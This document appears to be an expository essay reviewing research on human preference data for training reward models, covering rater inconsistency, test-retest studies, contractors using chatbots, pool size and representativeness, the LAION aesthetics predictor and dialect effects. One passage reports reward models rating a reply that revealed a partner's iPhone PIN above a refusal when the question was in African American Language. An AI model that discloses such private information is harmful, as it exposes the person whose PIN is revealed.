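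| Reason for the disagreement | What a developer can do about it |
|---|---|
| A slip | Add attention checks and take a majority vote |
| No opinion | Allow ties, and give the answer little weight |
| Different readings of the question | Rewrite the instructions or split the question |
| A difference of taste | Keep both answers, for instance with personalised reward models |

A remedy that doesn't fit the cause of the disagreement can do harm. A majority vote cancels out mistakes, but it also overrules people whose taste differs from the majority's. A personalised reward model trained on mistakes will learn preferences that nobody has. Hiring more raters won't help much if half of them interpret the question differently from the rest.

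### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers have spent years refining how they combine raters' answers without checking whether those answers express preferences at all. Their position paper, published at the machine learning conference ICML, takes most of its ideas from survey research.

In 1964, Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their two answers were often only weakly related. Many apparently had no stable opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option can greatly change a survey's results.

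Other people form a preference only when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. Psychologists have found that a person may choose A over B and then give B the higher score. People also respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", which mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such constructed preferences can be useful. Someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. But the choice may depend on wording or presentation order, which a model shouldn't learn to exploit.

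Different readings of the question are harder to detect. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can apply their definition consistently, so asking them again won't reveal the problem. A developer has to interview the raters or check whether the question works differently for different groups.

### How consistent raters were

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two datasets where the same person had judged identical or similar items. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

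In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of scores (20%) were inconsistent, but the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. Both figures can be right only if the less consistent half of the raters supplied no more than about a third of the pairs, so the 56% figure may be based on very few pairs per rater.

In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the rater had scored the same exchange more than once. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to the rater having no opinion and 14 to constructed preferences. Four looked like measurement failures. In one of these, a reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 one time and 1 another. They judged only one case to be a genuine but unsettled view.

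The counts make these categories look more clear-cut than they are. The researchers diagnosed "no opinion" when the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, so inconsistent scores for greetings fell into that category almost by definition. The 44 cases also exclude repeated scores that changed little or not at all, so they can't show how often raters lack opinions in general.

PluriHarms contained three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to increase the reactor's output by manipulating boron and suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues think the rater responded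 to the wording. The rater may also not have known what boron does in a reactor, in which case better instructions would help more than a consistency filter.

The paper's most striking result is that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Raters in the less consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the others, so their inconsistency didn't simply average out. (The abstract describes 13 points as the effect of removing raters. But it is the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6 or 7 points.)

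The reversals show that the choice of raters matters, but they don't show that the remaining raters were right. Someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a consistency test tends to favour strict raters. Using the test may remove a sincere, more lenient view along with the noise. Some close votes would also flip if the developer removed raters at random. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering raters produces a better reward model.

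The researchers argue against the simpler explanation that raters weren't paying attention, because inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and answered consistently on clear-cut items. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it with a questionnaire about those traits and has to repeat some questions to detect it.

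The PluriHarms results concern harm, and the PRISM results concern conversations that often touched on values, so applying them to aesthetic judgement is an inference. Ghafouri and colleagues think clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences. I expect trouble mainly with near-ties, such as two competent paragraphs about the same sunset.

 

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) suggests a way to spot such cases without asking anyone twice. The study recorded how raters read two chatbot responses before choosing between them. Raters who went back and forth between the responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others, probably because they were undecided.

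### Ten designers, nine criteria and a test for factions

Graphic design offers more direct evidence about taste. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called TASTE (unrelated to Anthropic's benchmark of research proposals). Ten professional designers ranked posters, logos, presentations and other designs made by four image generators. Five judged aesthetic criteria, and the other five judged how well the designs followed a written description. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts.

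The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 0 on average for random rankings and 1 for identical ones. The figures in the table are agreement rates on pairs of designs, calculated as (1 + τ) / 2.

| Group | Criterion | Agreement rate | Prompts with a majority cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | Overall preference | 58% | 15% |
| Aesthetics | Mood and tone | 57% | 13% |
| Aesthetics | Visual hierarchy | 56% | 9% |
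| Aesthetics | Colour harmony | 55% | 14% |
| Aesthetics | Typographic craft | 56% | 8% |
| Description | Overall preference | 58% | 15% |
| Description | Colour accuracy | 57% | 11% |
| Description | Spatial accuracy | 59% | 15% |
| Description | Correct text | 61% | 6% |
| Random rankings | | 50% | 21% |

Agreement between designers was slightly above chance on every criterion. By the same measure, people agree about 57% of the time on sushi and 61% on films. Designers agreed most on whether the requested text appeared correctly and least on colour harmony, as one would expect if some criteria have clearer rules than others.

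Splitting the question into criteria didn't make the designers agree more. In the aesthetics group, they agreed slightly more on overall preference than on any of the four specific criteria. This suggests that they probably didn't disagree mainly because they read "better" differently, although the comparison is loose because the prompts differed. Definitions did matter when the designers flagged elements that the image generator had made up. The share of designs they called major failures ranged from 3% to 26% depending on the designer, and Zhu and colleagues propose tightening the instructions.

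The last column of the table comes from a test for rival factions. Suppose three designers rank posters A, B and C as follows:

- Designer 1: A, B, C
- Designer 2: B, C, A
- Designer 3: C, A, B

Designers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, designers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and designers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each designer is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Cycles are more common with factions like these than with random rankings, and rarer with a weak shared ranking and some individual variation.

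With five designers and four designs, random rankings would produce a cycle for 21% of prompts. The observed rate was lower on all nine criteria, and on four of them the difference was too large to attribute to chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking and aren't split into rival factions.

That conclusion goes too far, because two camps can't produce a cycle if the members of each vote together. If three designers rank the posters A, B, C and two rank them C, B, A, the majority always follows the first three. The test is only good at detecting three or more camps. The researchers' comparison of individual designers is more useful, since two camps would tend to appear as two clusters. They found one designer in each group who disagreed with the others more than anyone else did. That designer might have unusual taste or might have been careless, and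 the only way to tell is to ask the same designer again.

### Asking the same rater again

In a test-retest study, raters judge the same outputs a second time, ideally after they have forgotten their first answers and with the order reversed. Any judgments that change between the two rounds can't reflect stable taste.

This makes it possible to split disagreement into two parts. For a given pair of outputs, let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that two raters choose the first output. If their answers on different occasions are independent, then on average

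disagreement between raters = disagreement with themselves + (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose two raters disagree on 30 of 100 pairs, and each changes 20 answers on a retest. This would happen if both had firm preferences on 60 pairs and effectively tossed a coin on the other 40. The coin tosses account for 20 of their disagreements, which leaves 10 pairs where they have firm and opposite preferences. If each had changed only 4 answers, 26 of the 30 disagreements would be between firm preferences.

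| | Raters who waver | Raters who are sure |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between two raters | 30% | 30% |
| Answers each rater changes on a retest | 20% | 4% |
| Disagreement from stable differences | 10% | 26% |

A personalised reward model would learn little from the first pair of raters and a lot from the second. The overall disagreement rate doesn't show which kind of raters a developer has. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), for example, experts disagreed on 29% of pairs of research reports, and more often about the arts than about law, but either column could describe these experts. A retest could show how much of HUMAINE's 66% ceiling comes from people changing their minds.

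Some of the stable disagreement may come from misunderstanding rather than taste, since a rater who consistently misreads the question will give the same answer twice. Raters can also change their scores for reasons other than indecision. When two raters scored 250 texts again for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), each rater's new scores matched the other's new scores better than their own earlier ones, probably because the two had come to understand the task in the same way.

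### What retests have found

Psychologists have used this method for years. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (2018) found that the same person's two ratings of how dominant a face looked correlated at 0.62, while different people's ratings correlated at 0.37, which suggests a good deal of personal taste. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (2024) found that people's two ratings of the same voices correlated at only 0.49 on average, but 59% to 75% of the stable variation reflected personal taste, so people who rate inconsistently can still have tastes of their own.

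Broad tastes in art look very stable. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) examined 553 people's ratings of artworks, and most of them had rated hundreds. Each person's preference for abstract over figurative art, measured on half the works, correlated at 0.96 with the same preference measured on the other half. This comparison wasn't a retest over time, and averaging over so many works hides any inconsistency about individual ones. But it does show that a developer with enough ratings from one person can find a reliable pattern in them.

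Ratings of individual images are less stable. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026), Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi asked 30 people in their twenties to rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5, and to rate 45 of them again more than two weeks later. An AI system that had interviewed each person and learned from their other ratings predicted the original scores with an average error of 0.55 points, which was smaller than the error of people's own second ratings.

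This result is less remarkable than it sounds, because a person's second rating has its own variation, while a model can predict the person's typical rating. If ratings vary randomly around a stable liking, a model that predicted that liking perfectly would have an average error about 71% as large as the average gap between the person's two ratings.

A rater's standard can also shift. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater scored some images again after six months. Agreement between the two sets of scores was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.54, and most scores that changed moved by one step. The researchers thought the images were clear enough and that the rater's sensitivity to errors in how the images represented the community had changed.

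The evidence on writing comes from very few people. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) had one Italian and one German rater reassess written descriptions of video. Their overall quality ratings were stable, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.80, but the reasons they gave were less stable. Kappa was as low as 0.04 for whether a description lacked context, and 0.29 for whether it described a character badly.

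*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) found something similar. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "disruption" or "return", then repeated the task at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries stayed much the same, with kappas between 0.47 and 0.73, but the labels often changed, with kappas between 0.17 and 0.29. The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the changes.

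If this holds more widely, it complicates writing rubrics, because a rater might reliably recognise a good text without reliably saying what is good about it. Shvets notes that researchers rarely measure how well raters agree with themselves, so we largely don't know how much of the disagreement about short stories comes from individual raters being inconsistent.

### Judgements that aren't the rater's own

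All of these methods assume that the person who submitted a rating made the judgement themselves. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 404 Media, September 2026) reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for using a chatbot to do the work. One said that people did this "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which hires some of the contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

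According to internal documents that Cox obtained, the people who check contractors' work are not allowed to use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. They look instead for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. The first two clues may reveal that AI wrote a critique, but they don't apply when a contractor only clicks on the better of two answers.

Nobody knows how common this is among preference raters. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes an analysis that found little sign of chatbots in survey data, except on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they appeared to have completed 16% of responses. Answering surveys is a different task from rating AI outputs, and people who only ask a chatbot for advice may be harder to detect.

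*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* warns that chatbot use can make workers' output more alike. This can make preference data look better by raising agreement between raters. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of pairs, and each independently hands half of the pairs to the same chatbot. If the chatbot always gives the same answer and agrees with each person 70% of the time, the agreement rate rises to about 78%. A developer might think the raters share a clearer standard, even though half of their answers came from the chatbot. Shared working conditions could have a related effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes, without testing it, that stress might push many raters' choices in the same direction, in which case averaging wouldn't remove the bias.

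A retest could be misleading too, because a rater who asks the same chatbot twice may seem to have very stable taste. Shvets suggests treating too much stability as a warning, since AI models repeated their labels far more consistently than the human expert did. But the models repeated the task almost immediately, while the expert waited weeks or months. The comparison also included only one human, so it would be unfair to dismiss a rater just for being very consistent.

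Some developers let raters consult AI. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, let its raters use search engines and leading language models. That makes sense for checking facts or code, but it's risky for matters of taste. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowd workers' answers on a deliberately ambiguous task moved towards a language model's suggestions. A reward model trained on such answers would partly learn an existing model's taste.

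Developers can make cheating harder. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) banned AI use, blocked known browser agents and flagged people who copied text from the task. It also put three attention checks in every batch of 30 posts and excluded the work of anyone who failed two. The paper acknowledges that no procedure can rule out AI use completely.

Attention checks can also catch raters who don't want to help. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. Random choices would be inconsistent on a retest, but someone who always picked the worst answer would seem to have stable, unusual taste. To catch them, a developer needs some pairs in which one answer is so bad that no honest rater would choose it.

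## How many raters are needed and whom they represent

Even honest, attentive raters who know their own taste can give a developer the wrong idea of what people like. There may be too few raters, or a few members of a large pool may supply most of the judgements. The whole pool may also have different taste from the people who will use the model, in which case hiring more raters like them only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong group's taste.

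### What extra raters add

Suppose a developer wants to know how much people like abstract paintings on a scale from 1 to 10. It recruits N people at random, and each of them scores K paintings. People differ in how much they like such paintings on average, and t is the standard deviation of those differences. Each score also varies around the rater's own average, with a standard deviation of s, because some paintings are better than others and people are inconsistent. The variance of the pool's mean score is then

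t² / N + s² / (N × K)

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the pool's average and the whole population's. The table assumes t = 1 and s = 1.5.

| Raters | Judgements each | Total judgements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10 | 180 | 0.26 |
| 18 | 1,000 | 18,000 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.05 |

Collecting a hundred times as many judgements from the same 18 people barely helps, because extra judgements shrink only the second term. The 500 raters do far better with less than a third as many judgements.

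Reward models have the same limit. Combining similar pairs averages out raters' mistakes, but if 18 people cast all the votes on abstract paintings, the model learns what those 18 people think of the paintings.

The number of raters a developer needs also depends on how divided people are. If 70% of the population would choose the same one of two stories, a random sample of 15 people has a 95% chance of producing the right majority. The same accuracy takes about 65 people if 60% would choose it, and about 270 if 55% would. However, the closer the split, the fewer extra people a wrong choice disappoints.

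When some raters do more work than others, the pool is effectively smaller than it looks. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of the judgements that each rater supplies, the pool captures differences in taste about as well as

1 / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

raters who contribute equally. For 100 equal raters, this is 100. If one of the 100 supplies half the judgements and the other 99 share the rest, it falls to 4.

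Adding raters does not correct a skewed pool. Suppose all the raters belong to photography clubs, and club members rate abstract paintings half a point lower than the model's users do. With 500 raters, the standard error is only 0.05, but the average rating for abstract paintings will still be about half a point too low.

If a group is underrepresented in the pool, the developer can give its raters' judgements more weight, but this makes the result less precise. Suppose 30% of users belong to a group that supplies only 10 of the 500 raters. Counting those 10 people as 30% of the pool removes the skew, but the result is only as precise as one from 100 raters recruited in the right proportions. Weighting can't correct for a group with no raters or for a difference that nobody recorded.

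### InstructGPT's forty raters

OpenAI's early rater pools were small. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the InstructGPT pool, which had about 40 contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. OpenAI kept the pool small so that researchers could stay in close contact with the contractors. To save money, it had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each.

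Contractors had to pass a screening test, which partly measured how often they agreed with the researchers. OpenAI aimed for at least 75% agreement, though it didn't apply this strictly. It couldn't legally hire people by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech for. Of the nineteen contractors who answered a survey about themselves, about three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

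Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the reward model had merely learned the habits of these contractors. They divided them into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The reward models correctly predicted the choices of people they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of new people 69.6% of the time. The researchers also hired raters who had supplied no training data and not taken the screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did.

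Both results suggest that 40 people were enough to learn what this sort of contractor likes. They are much weaker evidence about anyone else's preferences, because the new raters came from the same two suppliers. GPT-3 was also easy to beat. The original contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and people with quite different tastes could agree on a gap that wide. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and themselves.

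Three years earlier, *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) had recommended testing on new people. The paper studied three datasets of language questions written by crowd workers. In one, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions, and one person wrote 24% of them. A model could usually recognise that person's questions from the text alone. Telling a model who had written each question raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%.

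Geva and colleagues then tested models on OpenBookQA questions by five people whose work was not in the training data. They repeated this with five different sets of writers, and accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower each time than in an ordinary test of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell only about half the time. To check whether some writers' questions were just harder, the researchers moved a small share of a prolific writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the rest of that writer's questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and one other dataset, so much of the difficulty came from the models' unfamiliarity with the writer.

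A written question gives a model far more to recognise than a click does, so the effect is probably smaller for simple choices. But developers also train models on demonstrations, edits and critiques, and a model could learn a prolific contributor's habits from those.

### The LAION aesthetics predictor

The widely used aesthetics predictor from LAION, a non-profit that creates open datasets, has all three problems. It is trained on ratings from 1 to 10 and estimates how much people would like a picture. LAION used it to filter billions of captioned images from the web, and Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on the filtered set. Researchers still use the score to judge generated images, although it predicted users' choices no better than chance in Kirstain and colleagues' test.

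Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, investigated whose taste the predictor had learned. They pieced together its history from a blog post, code, datasets and an unlisted video that they found through an old message on LAION's Discord server. The predictor learned from three sets of ratings:

| Dataset | Images | Who rated them | Average ratings per image |
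|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530, mainly photographs | Members of an online photography contest site | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from the web | 18 LAION volunteers | 1.5 |

LAION-Logos has too few raters. Its 18 volunteers gave about 2,200 ratings each, which is similar to the case of 18 raters with 1,000 judgements in the earlier table, where more ratings from the same people hardly help.

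Simulacra Aesthetic Captions has more raters, but 50 of the 294 supplied 87.4% of the ratings. Even if the ratings were split evenly within those 50 and within the other 244, the dataset would be equivalent to one with only about 65 equally active raters. The true figure is probably lower, since the most active raters are unlikely to have contributed equally. The dataset's documentation warns that participants were mostly Western and educated, and that their taste would "lean STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

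AVA has about 54 million votes, but they come from people who used an English-language photography site between 2002 and 2012. They also answered a different question, because contestants judged how good a photograph was for a theme such as skyscapes. The AVA paper found that pictures with widely spread votes tended to be unconventional. The LAION predictor trains on each picture's average score, so it can't distinguish a photograph that divides people from one that everybody finds mediocre.

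Caldas Vianna, in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, makes a similar complaint about rating sites and chat forums in general. Anyone can vote, but most voters are already interested in synthetic images and know where to vote on them. Caldas Vianna wants ratings from people in the Global South and from people who don't use image generators, or even computers.

Schuhmann's own taste also shaped the predictor. He built it alone and chose a simple design because it "worked best just from visual inspection". He included each dataset once because that suited his "subjective taste", which meant about 60% of the training images came from the photography site. He seems to have seen the predictor as a first attempt, since he invited volunteers to try other designs and larger datasets. By January 2026, LAION had not released a replacement.

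### Which pictures score well

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored at least 6.5, a threshold that researchers often use to select high-quality images.

| Museum department | Images | Median score | Images scoring at least 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
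| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

The high-scoring Asian works were nearly all Japanese woodblock prints, and two artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of them. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor's scores reflect white, Western taste, and call this an "imperial gaze".

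The museum scores only partly support that conclusion. European sculpture and decorative arts had almost the same median score as art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art scored lowest. The predictor seems to give low scores to photographs of objects, wherever the objects come from, and high scores to flat, realistic pictures. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the pattern. But whatever the reason, a developer who filters images at a score of 6.5 will remove all the African art from the training data.

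The preference for realism is even clearer in WikiArt, a collection of 81,444 mostly Western and modern works. Antoine Blanchard and Edouard Cortès painted realistic French street scenes, and 376 of their 384 pictures scored at least 6.5, compared with one of the 1,348 works by Picasso, Warhol and Dalí and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. The preference isn't absurd, since plenty of people would rather hang a Cortès than a Picasso, but a generator trained only on high-scoring images would have very little art in other styles to learn from.

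In LAION's own filtered dataset, captions that mention women were more common among images scoring at least 6.5 than among the rest, while captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. Captions that mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more common among the high-scoring images, and those that mention Jews or Muslims were less common. Only 26 of the roughly 625,000 high-scoring images had a caption with "Latino" or a related word. Captions are an imperfect guide to what a picture contains, since people often mention a person's ethnicity only when they think it unusual.

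Taylor and colleagues interpret the result for women as a "male gaze", in which pictures of women exist to please men. The finding about captions fits this interpretation, but their result for nude paintings does not fit it well. Nudes were among the lowest-scoring genres in WikiArt, with 3 of 1,923 reaching 6.5.

### Whether the raters caused the bias

The predictor favours the images one would expect Western photographers and AI enthusiasts to like, but that doesn't prove that the raters caused this preference. About 60% of the training images came from a photography site, so the predictor may favour realism because it was trained on few other styles. It also scores CLIP's summary of each image rather than the image itself, and CLIP has biases of its own. Taylor and colleagues accept that an audit can establish a bias without conclusively explaining it, which is why they also studied the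 predictor's history. A direct test would be to have a different group rate the same images, train a second predictor on their ratings and compare the two predictors.

In the master's thesis *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets* (Delft University of Technology), Offerman (2023) found that online workers from different regions didn't differ in how much they liked a set of images. This gives some reason to doubt that where raters live matters much. But the samples were small and all the images showed buildings, so people from different regions might still disagree about portraits or religious art.

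Offerman also found that asking how much people like an image on a scale from 1 to 10, as LAION did, worked as well as questions with more scientific support. The predictor's scores partly matched people's ratings but diverged most at the extremes, which is a problem because developers use the predictor to pick the best images.

### Language missing from the data

A pool can also leave people out through the language in its data. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black people speak in the United States and Canada. The researchers translated 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into this variety using rules that its speakers had checked.

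All 17 models became less accurate on the translated text, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the question was in mainstream English, but scored an answer that revealed the PIN higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

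The models also scored the mainstream version of an answer higher than its translation, even when the prompt was in African American Language. Unnatural translations may be part of the reason. Speakers rated sentences translated with one set of the rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

Results for text written by people were mixed. On 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets and their mainstream equivalents, nine models scored the African American Language version higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no clear preference. The models had to score these texts without prompts, which is not how reward models are normally used. The loss of accuracy is therefore better established than a general tendency to score the dialect lower.

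Mire and colleagues found that the models' training data contained little African American Language, and suggest this is a plausible but partial explanation. If they are right, recruiting more Black raters wouldn't be enough, and the developer would also need prompts and answers in the dialect.

A developer also shouldn't assume that speakers of African American Language want answers in the dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot using the dialect less trustworthy than one using standard English. Someone who doesn't speak the dialect could easily guess wrong about whether speakers want a chatbot to use it.

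### Building a broader pool

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the pool of raters is much broader. This is the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found people giving inconsistent scores. It contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers encouraged them to discuss values and controversial issues. They scored the replies without being told what made a reply good.

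*PRISM-X* (2026) describes two samples of 300 people each that matched the British and American populations by age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, Kirk and colleagues ran separate studies in 33 countries so that the places with the most online workers wouldn't dominate. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so wages for the whole dataset came to about £16,000, which is little compared with the cost of training a large model.

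Even so, participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them used English. They were also people who do paid tasks online, and matching the sample to the census doesn't correct for that.

Model rankings depended on who took part. Compared with the overall ranking, one model was four places lower among Americans, another was seven places lower in Asia, and a third was seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found it hard to separate the top ten models using random samples of 100 people. Rankings also varied by topic. One model did well in conversations about controversial subjects but poorly when people could talk about anything, and another did the reverse.

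Kirk and colleagues then simulated small groups choosing a model for everyone. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the American or British sample, picked the model that the group rated highest, and measured how well the whole sample liked it. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that others liked less. Groups of 100 American men chose worse models for the population than groups of 100 from the full American sample.

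Groups of 100 white Americans did slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups of the same size, but they left non-white people worse off. Judging a pool of raters by average satisfaction is therefore risky. White people were a majority of the sample, so a choice that suits them can raise the average even if it is worse for everyone else.

The American sample's most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time, even though they were comparing it with at most three others. A representative pool of raters can identify the most popular model, but most people would still prefer a different one.

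A broad pool of raters also needs varied outputs to judge. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset meant to bring a wider range of people into preference training, and argues that existing collection methods can't learn some of the preferences people have. For example, raters from any country who see only river metaphors can't show that they are tired of them. The paper adds that a developer needn't satisfy every preference it learns about.

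### When a pool should be representative

OpenAI's 40 contractors seem unrepresentative of humanity, but OpenAI did not hire them to represent it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles raters might have.

Under what Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' standard to cases the designers have no time to judge. The best raters are those who most often decide as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them. InstructGPT mostly worked this way. Under this approach, raters aren't meant to represent the public, and disagreements between them count as errors.

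Raters can also supply evidence about things the designers don't know. For factual questions, such as whether an experiment would work, designers need raters with expertise. For questions about harm, they may need raters in varied situations, since outsiders often fail to foresee how a decision will hurt someone. To learn what a community likes, they need a pool of raters that resembles it.

Finally, raters can have authority, meaning their decision counts because of who they are, not because they are likely to be right. Coyne compares a pool of such raters to a small legislature. Its members should be a random, representative sample of the public, and the developer has to agree in advance to follow their decisions.

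| What the raters do | Whom to recruit | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who agree with the designers | A company's house style for summaries |
| Supply evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Whether a proposed experiment would work |
| Supply evidence about preferences | A sample of the people in question | Which stories a publisher's readers enjoy |
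| Exercise authority | A random sample of the public | Whether a chatbot should take sides in a political dispute |

A developer that mixes these up can defeat its own purpose. If it wants to know what readers enjoy but removes raters who disagree with the staff, it will learn what the staff enjoy. Coyne finds a mild case of this in InstructGPT. OpenAI selected raters for agreeing with its researchers, but also for how well they recognised speech that different cultural groups find sensitive, which the researchers might have missed. A worse mistake is to claim that the public or a panel of experts set the standard when the developer kept control, because this makes the developer look less responsible for the results than it is.

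Coyne mainly recommends extension for style, arguing that a chatbot has no correct tone and that the company owns the product. That seems reasonable for a company with many competitors and a distinctive voice. It is less convincing when a few models write much of what people read, because one company's house style then affects many people who never chose it.

Training the LAION predictor with 18 volunteers was reasonable for someone who wanted a model to find pictures they like. But when other developers treat its score as a general measure of beauty, they assume it reflects the preferences of a much wider public, and the ratings can't support that assumption.

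### How much a skewed pool matters

This effort may still be worthwhile even though demographics explained only about 1% of the variation in how people judged in Prolific's HUMAINE study, because the effects on rankings of whole models were larger. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), an analysis of HUMAINE data, compared each model's rank within a group to its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because some groups are small. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) lists between 1,392 and 14,266 votes per ethnic group in the part of the data it used.

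The two findings are compatible. Suppose a trait divides people into two equal groups and explains 1% of the variation in their scores. The groups' averages then differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. If one person from each group scores the same story, the one from the more favourable group gives the higher score only about 56% of the time, so a person's group is a poor predictor of their taste. But two models with nearly equal averages could easily swap ranks depending on which group a developer asks.

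The same example shows roughly when a developer should worry about skew. An estimate from a pool drawn entirely from one of the two groups would be off by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 100 raters, the standard error is also about a tenth, so in a smaller pool chance adds more error than skew does. With 1,000 raters, the error from skew is about three times the standard error, and recruiting from the other group helps far more than adding another thousand people from the same group.

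The gap between groups will be much wider than this for some questions, perhaps including questions about dialect. The groups that matter may also differ from those in a census. The people who rated images for LAION differed from the public most obviously in their enthusiasm for AI art, and a developer could match a pool of raters perfectly to the public by age, gender and ethnicity and still fill it with enthusiasts.
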